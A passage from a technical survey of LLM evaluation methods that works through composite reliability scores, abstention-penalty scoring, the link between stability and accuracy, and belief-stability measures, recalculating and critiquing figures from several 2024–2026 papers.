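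f = (o − r) / (1 − 2r).

Suppose a strict scorer's verdict flips between two wordings on 150 of 1,000 questions. A judge scoring the same responses finds 50 flips, and when it scores each response twice, its verdicts differ on 1% of responses.

| Step | Flips remaining | Explanation for the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scorer | 150 | |
| Judge, same responses | 50 | net effect of the strict scorer's errors |
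| Corrected for the judge's noise | 41 | (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.98 |

After the correction, the model's correctness is estimated to have really changed in about 41 flips. Repeated runs of each wording can show how many of these come from the wording and how many from random sampling. The correction removes only errors that vary between the judge's two verdicts. If a judge always rejects a certain style of answer, it will make the same error both times, and only the human readers can detect it.

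Rescoring can't recover an answer the model never finished or convert option probabilities into written answers. The first case needs a new run with a longer limit, and the second needs a new run that records the model's written answer. Comparing harnesses also needs new runs, with the model, the effort setting and the scorer held fixed.

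## Scores that combine performance with uncertainty

Ranking models by accuracy, flip rate, entropy and calibration error can produce four different orders. Someone choosing a model, or a developer deciding whether a new version is fit for release, needs a single order. A composite score provides one by combining several measures into one number. Its designer has to choose the components, put them on comparable scales, weight them and pick a formula, and any of these choices can change which model comes first.

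Suppose model F is 90% accurate with a flip rate of 20%, and model G is 85% accurate with a flip rate of 5%. If the score is accuracy minus w times the flip rate, F scores higher when w is below one third and G scores higher when it is above. The weight w is how many points of accuracy a user would give up to lower the flip rate by one point. Testing the two models cannot determine w, because it depends on how much errors and inconsistencies harm that user.

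The formula also affects how much strength on one component can make up for weakness on another. A sum gives components of 0.9 and 0.1 the same score as 0.5 and 0.5, while a product gives 0.09 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second. A third option is damping, in which one component reduces the penalty for another.

### Utility, entropy and a damping term

Karimov and Alekberli (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Framework for Stability Analysis of Large Language Models*, use damping. They analyse 80 existing results, from four models on 20 scenarios that involve ambiguity, missing information or conflicting constraints. Their baseline is

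E = U − S,

where U is utility and S is what they call entropy, a score for uncertainty or disorder. They then define

E* = U − S/(1 + B),

where B is the average of two proxies for a model's internal structure. One is for the coherence of its outputs and the other for self-correcting behaviour, such as calibrated confidence and safe refusals. The idea is that a well-organised system suffers less from disorder, so a larger B reduces the penalty.

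E* was higher than E in all 80 results, by 0.0299 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.0247 to 0.0351 and a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸. Karimov and Alekberli take this as support for including the damping term. But subtracting one formula from the other gives

E* − E = S − S/(1 + B) = S·B/(1 + B),

which is positive whenever S and B are. Both were positive in every result, so E* had to be higher every time, and the significance test could not have come out differently.

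The table gives the averages for each model. For Gemini-1.5, for example, E* is 0.9545 − 0.1480/1.8485 = 0.8744.

| Model | U | S | 1 + B | E | E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 0.9895 | 0.0120 | 1.8518 | 0.9775 | 0.9830 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9845 | 0.0440 | 1.9539 | 0.9406 | 0.9620 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.9695 | 0.0517 | 1.9062 | 0.9178 | 0.9424 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 0.9545 | 0.1480 | 1.8485 | 0.8065 | 0.8744 |

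A higher score does not show that a formula is better. By that standard, utility alone would be better than E*, because U exceeds E* by S/(1 + B), which is also always positive here. The average difference is 0.0341, more than the 0.0299 by which E* exceeds E.

U, E and E* all rank the four models in the same order. Of any two models, the one with higher utility also has lower S, so subtracting any fixed multiple of S leaves the order unchanged. Karimov and Alekberli varied the weights of the two proxies between 0 and 1 and found the ranking stable, which they take as a sign of robustness. With these averages, no weights in that range could have changed the ranking. Grok-3 comes first on all three scores even though it has the lowest coherence.

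The damping term also hardly varies. Across the 80 results, 1 + B ranges from 1.84 to 1.97, so E* is nearly the same as U − 0.53·S, which is the baseline with roughly half the penalty. Using the average value of B for every result would change no score by more than 0.004. The smaller penalty explains why E* scores are less spread out than E scores, which the paper presents as a finding. The narrower spread also weakens the claim that the framework discriminates better under high uncertainty, since the gap between the best and worst models is 0.171 on E and only 0.109 on E*.

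The paper describes S as the level of external disturbance or ambiguity in a scenario. All four models faced the same 20 scenarios, so their average S should be the same, but Gemini-1.5's is about 12 times Grok-3's. S must therefore depend at least partly on how the model responded. Utility was also scored in these scenarios, so any harm that the disturbance or ambiguity did to a model's performance should already have lowered U, and subtracting S may count that harm twice.

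The formula could still be useful if B varied more. If two models both had U = 0.95 and S = 0.15, the one with B = 0.2 would score 0.825 and the one with B = 1.5 would score 0.89. Ranking the second model higher would require evidence that models with a high B fail less often in use.

Karimov and Alekberli concede much of this. They say the link between entropy and the gain is partly built into the equation and they had no external failure labels, so they do not claim to predict real harm. They got the data through a private workflow and have not made them public, but they offer a redacted version on request if the owner agrees.

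### The Composite Reliability Score

Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, take a simple average of three components, each meant to run from 0 to 1. They tested ten open models on five sets of questions. Their perturbations were typos, translation into German and back, and word substitutions chosen to cause errors. The components are

calibration = 1 − ECE / (highest ECE among the models tested)

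robustness = 1 − (average loss of accuracy under perturbation / accuracy on the original questions)

uncertainty = (AUROC − 0.5) / 0.5.

ECE is expected calibration error, and AUROC here measures how well a model's uncertainty identifies its errors. A score of at least 0.8 puts a model in the "high" tier, which Salla and colleagues consider suitable for deployment with minimal supervision. Models scoring from 0.6 to 0.8 are "moderate" and need human oversight, and those with lower scores are "low".

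The calibration component depends on the highest ECE among the models tested. Falcon-7B had the highest, 0.062, so its calibration score is 0, while Mistral-8x22B, with 0.031, should score 0.50. If the researchers had added a model with an ECE of 0.31, Falcon-7B's calibration score would have been 0.80 and its composite score 0.27 higher. Because scores depend on which models are tested, fixed tiers make little sense, and scores from tests of different models can't be compared.

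The published scores also contain errors. In the table below, the second column is the score in the paper, and the third is the average of the three component values printed beside that score. The last column is the average of the printed robustness value and the calibration and uncertainty values recalculated from the paper's ECE and AUROC figures.

| Model | Published score | Average of published components | Recalculated from ECE and AUROC |
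|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8x22B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-3-7B | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The three lowest published scores do not equal the averages of their components. Correcting them moves Mistral-7B from the moderate tier to the low tier and gives LLaMA-3-7B and Falcon-7B much worse scores.

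A larger problem is that most of the component scores don't follow from the formulas. The paper gives Mistral-8x22B a calibration score of 0.91, but the formula gives 0.50. Salla and colleagues say they used predictions whose confidence had been corrected after training, but even the lowest corrected ECE they report for this model, 0.025, would give only 0.60. The printed values are closer to those from a scale on which the worst model scores 0 and the best scores 1. DeepSeek R1 also has a lower uncertainty score than Gemma 2 (0.63 against 0.71) despite a higher AUROC (0.878 against 0.852). With the stated formulas, no model reaches the high tier and five of the ten fall into the low one.

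Robustness is harder to check. The printed value of 0.78 for Mistral-8x22B means the model lost 22% of its accuracy under perturbation, but the loss given in the text is 6–7%. The two figures would agree if the latter were in percentage points and the model had answered only about 30% of the original questions correctly, which seems too low for a model of this size on such questions. Even with a robustness of 0.94, its recalculated composite score would be 0.73, still below the high tier.

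The paper doesn't report the models' accuracy on the original questions, so readers can't compare its ranking with one based on accuracy alone. It describes LLaMA-3-7B as having strong accuracy but poor calibration, and argues from this that accuracy is not enough. That conclusion may well be true, but without the accuracy figures we can't tell whether LLaMA-3-7B is an exception or whether the two rankings differ in general.

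Accuracy affects the composite score only through the share of it that remains after perturbation. A program that picks one of four options at random and always states a confidence of 25% would be perfectly calibrated, its accuracy wouldn't fall when someone reworded the question, and its AUROC would be 0.5. Its components would therefore be 1, 1 and 0, for a composite score of 0.67. That would place it in the moderate tier, level with the published score of Kimi K2.

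Salla and colleagues tried two other sets of weights, one favouring calibration and one favouring robustness, and report that the order of the top three and bottom three models did not change. This is largely because the printed calibration and robustness scores put all ten models in the same order apart from one tie, so shifting weight between them can't change much. When components agree this closely, neither the choice of weights nor the use of more than one component matters much.

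### Discounting the mean for variability

*Business Utility*, a score for agents that analyse company data, uses multiplication. In *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026) gave agents the records of a simulated supply chain and asked which combinations of supplier and product had caused poor quality and lost sales. They scored each answer by dividing the number of combinations in both the answer and the true list by the number in either. If there are four faulty combinations and an agent names three of them plus one that is not faulty, it scores 3/5, or 0.6.

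They tested 15 configurations of eight model families under four conditions, with five runs per condition. The score for each condition is

business utility = m × exp(−2.25 × CV^0.88),

where m is the mean score over the runs and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The constants 2.25 and 0.88 come from Tversky and Kahneman's work on how people weigh losses of money. Łabędzki and colleagues say that they borrow them to express the idea that instability reduces trust, and do not claim to have measured how managers behave.

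When a run on one item can only succeed or fail, the coefficient of variation contains no new information. With a success rate p, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so

CV = √((1 − p)/p).

Business utility then depends on the success rate alone.

| Success rate | CV | Discount | Business utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 95% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
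| 50% | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

For a single item, business utility depends only on accuracy but penalizes failures more heavily. An 80% success rate scores 0.24, which is about the chance of six or seven successes in a row. Over a whole benchmark, the result depends on whether we score each item separately or pool the results first. Model A from the first section always solves the same 80% of items and never solves the rest, while model B solves every item 80% of the time. If we average the scores for individual items, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.24. If we pool all the results first, both have a CV of 0.5 and score 0.24.

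Scores in the supply-chain test could take values between 0 and 1, so in that test the coefficient can add information that the mean does not give. Five runs that each score 0.5 have the same mean as runs scoring 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0.5, but the first set has a business utility of 0.50 and the second 0.07. Preferring the first set is debatable, because a manager who can easily recognise a perfect analysis would rather have the agent that produced the second set, for the same reason that a programmer with good tests cares about pass@k.

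Some of the results were close to the success-or-failure case. Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort had an average CV of exactly 2, the highest value possible with five runs. A CV of 2 occurs only when one run scores above zero and the other four score zero, so the model must have had a success rate of one in five in all four conditions, and its measured "instability" reflects only that rate.

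When all five runs score zero, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, and Łabędzki and colleagues set the CV to 0, as if the agent were perfectly stable. They warn about this convention, and its effect is visible in the results for GPT-5.4 mini with low effort. That configuration had an average score of 0.0027, and its figures imply that 19 of its 20 runs scored zero, yet its average stability discount of 0.754 was the second best of the 15 configurations. Its final score is still almost zero because the mean is, but the discount column would badly mislead anyone who read it by itself.

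Business utility ranks the 15 configurations much as the mean score does, with a rank correlation of 0.95. GPT-5.4 mini with extra-high effort moves the most, falling from fifth to ninth. Near the top, Gemini 3.1 Pro with high effort overtakes GPT-5.2 with extra-high effort because its runs varied less, even though its mean is lower (0.50 against 0.65). GPT-5.2 leads without a discount and Gemini leads with the constant at 2.25, so they would tie at some value in between. Nothing in the supply-chain task determines whether the constant should be above or below that value.

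Five runs also give a poor estimate of variability. If scores were normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from five runs would have a standard error of about 35% of the true standard deviation. Averaging over four conditions helps, but small differences in business utility remain weak evidence. Łabędzki and colleagues list the five runs and the choice of constants among their limitations.

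Their main comparison also depends on that choice of constant. Average business utility was 0.15 and the average mean score was 0.36, so they conclude that mean performance overstates how ready agents are. A smaller constant would have narrowed the gap. The underlying scores are more direct evidence for their case, since only one configuration, GPT-5.4 with extra-high effort, averaged above 0.66 (it reached 0.87).

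### Accuracy divided by the size of a prediction set

An earlier composite score, from Ye, Yang and colleagues' *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), used conformal prediction. This statistical method replaces a single answer with a set of answers and controls how often the set contains the correct one. The score measured uncertainty by the number of answers in the set.

Conformal prediction starts with questions whose answers are known. For each one, the experimenter records one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, then finds a threshold that about 90% of these values do not exceed. For each new question, the experimenter forms a set of every option whose own value is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes all options with a probability of at least 0.15. A question whose options have probabilities of 0.80, 0.10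 and lower gets a set of one, and a question with 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and lower gets a set of three. If the new questions come from the same source as the old ones, the set will contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time.

Uncertainty-aware accuracy, or UAcc, combines accuracy with the average size of these sets:

UAcc = accuracy × √K / average set size,

where K is the number of options. Ye and colleagues used six options, so UAcc equals accuracy when the average set has √6, or 2.45, options. It is higher for smaller sets and can reach 245%. The square root lets the score fall on either side of accuracy, but a value above 100% is not a share of anything.

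UAcc also depends heavily on how the sets are built. A second method adds up the probabilities from the most likely option downwards, and usually gives larger sets. Qwen-14B was 91.5% accurate on reading comprehension. Its sets averaged 1.00 options with the first method and 2.47 with the second, so the same outputs give a UAcc of either 224% or 91%. Ye and colleagues report the average of the two, 157.5%.

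Set size is related to accuracy, as Qwen-14B's sets show, because a model that is right more than 90% of the time can meet the target with one option per question. But models with very different accuracy can have sets of similar size. On choosing replies in a dialogue, InternLM-7B was 43.7% accurate and MPT-7B only 24.4%, but their sets averaged 3.63 and 3.59 options. Four of the six options were real candidates, and a model that only guessed among those four would need an average of 3.6 of them to reach 90%. InternLM-7B often picked the right answer, but when it didn't, it must have given the right answer so little probability that its sets had to be as large as a guesser's. A 90% target makes set size depend on a model's hardest questions, so set size provides information that accuracy doesn't.

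Ye and colleagues compared ten models with 6 to 14 billion parameters on five tasks. They emphasise that ranking by UAcc instead of accuracy can change which of two models comes out ahead. On summaries, for example, Llama-2-13B overtook Mistral-7B. Averaged over the tasks, however, the only difference between the two rankings was that Llama-2-13B and Qwen-7B swapped fourth and fifth place.

Conformal prediction requires the probability of every option, so it can't be used with services that withhold them, and this version works only for multiple-choice questions. Hua and colleagues also found that option probabilities depend far more on the prompt template than written answers do, although Ye and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging over three prompts. UAcc is now mainly of historical interest. The detailed tables in a later version of Ye and colleagues' paper omit it and report accuracy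 and set size separately, so readers can see the dialogue result, which they would miss with a single number.

### Penalising wrong answers more than abstentions

Two of the six options in that test were "I don't know" and "None of the above", and neither was ever correct. A model that answered "I don't know" therefore scored the same as one that gave a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine also gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but an abstention may still score lower than an answer judged fair despite containing a made-up fact.

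When a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason why models continue to hallucinate, meaning that they state plausible falsehoods with confidence, since developers optimise models for these benchmarks. They propose a different rule, which tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

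p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. The best policy is therefore to follow the instruction. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The paper prints 2 for the target of 0.75, but a penalty of 2 belongs to a target of two thirds.) A target of 0 gives ordinary accuracy.

This is also a composite score, the share of right answers minus a weighted share of wrong ones. Its weight is easier to justify than those of the other composites because it has a meaning outside the formula. At a target of 0.9, one error does as much harm as nine correct answers do good, and a hospital or a quiz site can judge whether that is true for its own use. The model is also given the weight before it answers, so it can take it into account when deciding whether to abstain. Kalai and colleagues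 point out that if the penalty is not stated, no single model will be best for everyone unless it is always right, because each model will have its own balance between answering and abstaining.

The rule can distinguish models A and B. Suppose A abstains on the 20% of items it would always fail, while B correctly estimates the same 0.8 chance of success on every item.

| Target t | Penalty | A | B | Either model, if it always answers |
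|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.80 | 0 | −1.00 |

At a target of 0.9, B scores best by never answering. A scores higher than B only because it can identify the items it fails, and its stability makes no direct difference.

As an earlier section reported, GPT-3.5 gave a few more correct answers and many more incorrect ones when it paraphrased SimpleQA questions before answering. Its accuracy rose, but under the same scoring with a penalty of 1, its score fell from −0.30 to −0.56.

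Like accuracy, the new score can hide instability. A model that abstains under one wording and gives a wrong answer under another will look cautious or reckless depending on which wording the benchmark uses. The rule also treats all errors as equally bad and has no category for an answer that hedges or omits a doubtful detail. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications but argue that three categories are better than two.

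Scoring errors lower the score more as the penalty grows. When a scorer marks a correct answer wrong, the model loses the point and also takes the penalty, a total loss of 1/(1 − t). If this happens on 2% of items, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, but at a target of t = 0.9 the score falls by 0.20. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an answer can fail an exact-match test because the list of accepted answers omits a valid one. A benchmark that adopts the new rule without checking its scorer could therefore penalize models for correct answers with unexpected wording.

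Researchers now use similar rules to train models as well as test them. *CalibraRL* (2026), a method for models that answer from supplied documents, sorts responses into correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions, and discourages both errors and unnecessary abstentions. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), most such training uses a fixed penalty, which builds in an attitude to risk that users can't change later. An earlier method put the confidence target in the prompt, but its developers reported that the model did not learn to adjust its behavior to the target.

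Kalai and colleagues suggest detecting this failure by asking the same questions with several targets and comparing the shares of right and wrong answers across targets. As the target rises, a model that follows the instruction should answer fewer questions, and its remaining answers should be right more often than the target requires. If the shares stay the same at every target, the model is not following the instruction, even if it scores well at one of them.

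## Testing stability scores against accuracy alone

A composite score can have sensible weights and still provide no information beyond accuracy. Showing that a stability score beats the utility-only baseline is harder because stability and accuracy are mathematically linked.

### Why accurate models look stable

Let pᵢ again be the chance that a model answers item i correctly under a randomly chosen wording, and let p̄ be the average over items, which is the model's accuracy. If a correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one 0, the variance of the score over all items and wordings is p̄(1 − p̄). Some of it lies between items, because some are harder than others, and the rest lies within them:

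average within-item variance = p̄(1 − p̄) − variance of pᵢ across items.

Stability measures capture the within-item variance. The expected PromptSensiScore (PSS), the chance that two wordings of an item differ in correctness, is exactly twice this variance. Because the variance of pᵢ can't be negative, accuracy limits how unstable a model can be. At 95% accuracy the within-item variance can't exceed 0.0475, while at 60% it can reach 0.24, about five times as much. An accurate model therefore tends to look stable even if its few errors fall at random.

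Dividing by the ceiling corrects for this:

corrected instability = average within-item variance / [p̄(1 − p̄)].

The result is 0 for model A, which always fails the same items, and 1 for model B, which has the same chance of answering each item correctly. It equals one minus Fleiss' kappa, the agreement coefficient used earlier for answers under different templates. If a model answered c of an item's k wordings correctly, the estimated variance within that item is c(k − c)/[k(k − 1)].

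The correction can reverse a comparison. Suppose model H has 95% accuracy and a PSS of 0.06, and model J has 60% accuracy and a PSS of 0.12. J is twice as unstable by the raw score, but H has 63% of the instability that its accuracy allows (0.06/0.095) and J has only 25% (0.12/0.48). J mostly fails the same questions each time, while H's errors fall on different questions more often. The raw score better describes the experience of a user who rewords a question, because correctness will change half as often with H. The corrected score is better for testing whether stability adds information beyond accuracy.

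The corrected score becomes less reliable as accuracy approaches 100%, because it then depends on only a few failures. Scoring errors also distort it more. If a scorer mislabels 1% of answers at random, a perfectly stable model gets a corrected score of about 0.18 at 95% accuracy and about 0.04 at 60% accuracy, instead of 0.

### How closely stability follows accuracy

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) make the best case for ignoring stability scores. They ran nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, under 24 configurations that varied the phrasing, the number of worked examples, random noise in the prompt and the temperature. They called a model robust on a question if it gave the same answer in all 24. Across models and datasets, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. They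 conclude that a model becomes robust once it masters a task, and that researchers could spend less effort on measuring robustness.

That figure mostly reflects differences between tasks, though. About 87% of the variation in the paper's reported accuracies is between the six datasets, and only 13% is between models on the same dataset. The datasets range from film reviews, where every model scored at least 95%, to GPQA, where the average was 45%. The regression therefore shows mainly that models answer hard datasets less consistently than easy ones. Someone choosing a model usually needs to know how much models differ on one task. On BoolQ, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. With 100 questions, that 22-point gap is more than three standard errors.

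Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compare robustness with a random baseline, the consistency expected if every question had the same chance of success. On the film reviews, this baseline was 33–54% and the models reached 81–94%. The models were almost certain to exceed the baseline, because for a given average accuracy, strict accuracy is lowest when every question has the same chance of success. For example, a model that always answers half the questions correctly and has a 92% chance on each of the rest has an accuracy of 96%. It answers 57% of questions correctly in all 24 configurations, against a baseline of 0.96²⁴, or 38%. But the size of the gap shows that the models behave much more like A than like B.

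Their reanalysis of an older benchmark shows that very low accuracy can also raise a model's robustness score. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables, the most robust of 14 models was Llama 3.1 8B, with a robustness of 0.63 and an accuracy of 4%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate at 47%, had a robustness of 0.59. The benchmark defines robustness as one minus the average range of scores on an item, and the scores of a model that nearly always fails have almost no range. The ceiling p̄(1 − p̄) is as low near 0% accuracy as it is near 100%.

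Other papers present a correlation with accuracy as support for their measure. *RCScore* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between accuracy and the similarity of a model's responses across four instruction styles, and takes this as a sign that consistency is a valuable indicator of reliability. But a strong correlation means the new measure is likely to add less for anyone who already has the accuracy figure. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) makes a similar comparison between prompts instead of models. Across 132,000 prompt variations, it finds that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable under changes of style, though the variance ceiling alone would produce some of this pattern.

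### Four tests

Incremental validity is how well a score predicts an outcome after accounting for accuracy. Four tests are relevant to it, and each would establish something different.

| Test | What passing shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models of equal accuracy | The score measures something that accuracy does not | Whether the difference matters |
| Check whether the score changes a ranking or a decision | Someone would act differently | Whether the new choice is better |
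| Predict failures on new wordings or tasks, with accuracy held fixed | The score has incremental validity | Whether this holds in real use |
| Detect wrong answers item by item, against plain confidence | The score helps to decide which answers to check | Whether it is worth the extra runs |

Some comparisons pass the equal-accuracy test, such as the gpt-oss pair on BoolQ and the earlier Qwen-3 pair on MATH-500. Both pairs stand out among many, so they show that models with similar accuracy can differ in stability, but not how often they do. A fairer test would compare every pair of models whose accuracies are within a point of each other and report the full distribution of differences in stability.

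Passing the decision test means little on its own, since adding random numbers to accuracy would also change a ranking. Several scores still fail it. The three scores U, E and E* in the previous section ranked their four models identically. Rankings by average accuracy can also stay the same when models often change their answers. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of questions, on average, across the original wording and five paraphrases. Yet Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that model rankings stay stable under paraphrase, which fits the earlier result that average accuracy over paraphrases tracks original accuracy. A stability score is more likely to change a decision that involves a threshold, such as a rule that a customer-service model must give the same answer to 95% of questions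 in all five of their common wordings.

Accuracy alone can't show which items a model gets wrong, because it gives every item the same number and so has an AUROC of 0.5. The natural baseline for a stability score is the model's confidence in a single answer, but repeated sampling with the same number of runs is fairer, because a stability score also needs several runs. In Cox and colleagues' comparison, paraphrasing detected errors better than repeated sampling did.

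This test is too easy when the baselines are weak. *LPDS* (2026) proposes two distance measures for grading variants of reasoning problems and finds that they predict correctness much better than perplexity (how improbable the output is under the model) or self-certainty. But perplexity had an AUROC of 0.44–0.48 and self-certainty 0.54–0.56, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Beating them does not show that the distances would beat a good confidence score.

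### Designing a fair comparison

To predict failures with accuracy held fixed, an experimenter first has to choose an outcome that could depend on stability. The average failure rate on one new wording is unsuitable because, when the wording is drawn from the same source as before, accuracy already predicts that rate as well as anything can. Models A and B, for example, both fail 20% of the time on such a wording.

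Strict accuracy on new wordings has the opposite problem. For two wordings, its expected value is

p̄ − PSS/2,

which gives 0.80 for A and 0.64 for B. A stability score must help to predict this outcome if the old and new wordings come from the same source, so success would show only that the experimenter measured the score accurately. A more demanding test changes the source. For example, the experimenter could estimate stability from paraphrases and then count failures under typing errors, on a different task, or on questions as real users typed them.

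The wordings used to calculate the score also have to be separate from those used to count failures. If the same five paraphrases serve both purposes and one is faulty, the fault lowers the stability score and adds a failure, which makes the two appear related. With ten wordings, the experimenter can use five for each purpose. For the same reason, the outcome can't already be part of the score, since a composite that includes accuracy will automatically predict errors.

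A stability score can also seem more useful than it is when accuracy is poorly measured. If accuracy comes from a single run of 100 questions, a stability score based on ten runs of each question may improve the prediction simply because it carries information about the model's true accuracy that the single run didn't capture. Estimating accuracy from all the runs used for the stability score addresses this problem.

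The experimenter can then fit one prediction from accuracy alone and another from accuracy and stability together, and compare their errors on models that neither fit has used. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole items, with all their wordings, because answers to the same item are not independent. After removing the effect of accuracy, the correlation between stability and failures must reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant with 12 models, or 0.28 with 50. Both figures assume that the models are independent, but different sizes of one model family are not.

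### Belief stability under challenge

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) follow much of this design, but they hold fixed the model's confidence in a statement instead of its accuracy. They ask whether a model's belief in one statement can be more stable than its equally strong belief in another.

The idea comes from formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile, because it conflicts with something else that the model has not ruled out. For a believed statement P, Dies and colleagues define graded stability as

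γ(P) = the share of other statements x, among those the model does not disbelieve, for which Pr(P | x) > t,

where t is a threshold for belief. If P stays above the threshold given 180 of 200 such statements, γ is 0.90.

A language model has no list of beliefs, so the probabilities come from a probe, a classifier trained to read the model's internal state. For each statement, the probe gives probabilities that it is true, false or neither. The "neither" class contains statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. A statement counts as a belief if "true" is the most probable class. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among those beliefs, so a single borderline belief sets the threshold for a whole domain. A second probe reads the model's state for sentences of the form "Given x, P" and supplies the conditional probabilities.

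The tests covered 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, released in 2024 and early 2025, and used statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Average stability had a median across models of 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. It was not consistently related to a model's parameter count or depth.

Stability would be redundant if it followed from the probability of the belief itself. Dies and colleagues fitted a flexible curve to predict stability from that probability. On statements left out of the fit, it explained 46% of the variance in stability for cities, 39% for medicines and 47% for words. The unexplained part could be measurement noise, so they checked whether different models agreed about it. In 99.0% of comparisons between two models, statements that were more stable than predicted for one tended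 to be more stable than predicted for the other, though the median correlations were modest, from 0.23 to 0.31. They acknowledge that some of this agreement could come from using the same statements and the same kind of probe for every model.

For the behavioural test, they paired statements to which the probe gave similar probabilities of truth, without using stability or behaviour to form the pairs. They then asked the model whether each statement was true or false and challenged its answer three times, with remarks such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" Both statements in a pair received the same challenges in the same order. If u₀ is the probability that the model gives its first answer, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the probabilities of that same answer after each challenge, then

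movement = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂|) / 3.

For example, probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.70 give changes of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15, which result in a movement of 0.10. The main analysis kept only pairs in which the model's first answers agreed with the probe.

The less stable statement moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain (10 of 12 in each domain). The median difference was 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for words. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24.

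Chance alone would put about one of the 36 intervals entirely above zero, so finding 11 is good evidence that the effect exists for some models. If the combinations were independent, 30 positive results would also be very unlikely by chance, but all 12 models answered questions from the same pool and come from only four families. The effect is also small. A difference of 0.02 means the probability of the original answer moved about two percentage points more at each challenge.

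Part of the difference could also come from the model's ordinary confidence. The pairs had similar probabilities according to the probe, but not necessarily similar values of u₀, the model's own confidence when asked, and a model that starts at 0.75 has more room to move than one that starts at 0.99. Matching the pairs on u₀ as well would settle this. The result also depends on the probe. A support vector machine, another kind of classifier, broadly reproduced the findings, but a simpler probe gave less consistent behavioural results.

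Movement is not the same as failure either, because it counts changes in both directions, and a model ought to give up the false statements it believes. Dies and colleagues say that a wrong belief that resists all counterevidence would be very stable but not reliable, and that developers should not treat graded stability as a score to optimise. Of the experiments discussed here, theirs comes closest to testing incremental validity. Graded stability passes that test, but the behaviour it predicts, movement, is sometimes desirable.

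### Agreement with another stability measure

Researchers often validate a new stability measure by checking that it correlates with an existing one. A correlation shows that the two measure something in common, but that may be only accuracy. If two measures each have a correlation of 0.9 with accuracy and share nothing else, they will still have a correlation of 0.81 with each other.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look for instability that doesn't show in the answer. They hide different combinations of words in a question and record how the model's support for the correct answer changes. This lets them divide the support into interactions, the effects that groups of words have together beyond the effects of their parts. "Green" and "hand" jointly suggest a beginner, for instance, though neither does alone. In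 its simplest form, the interaction of two words is

I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither),

where v is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to the correct answer.

Interaction-based prompt sensitivity measures how much the important interactions change between two prompt templates that differ only in details such as capital letters and separators. For each interaction, it divides the absolute change by the average size of the two effects. The result reaches its maximum of 2 when the effect's sign reverses. Across 50 open models, scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest score is equivalent to every effect growing or shrinking by a factor of about 4.5. When the answer stayed the same, most of the important interactions still changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

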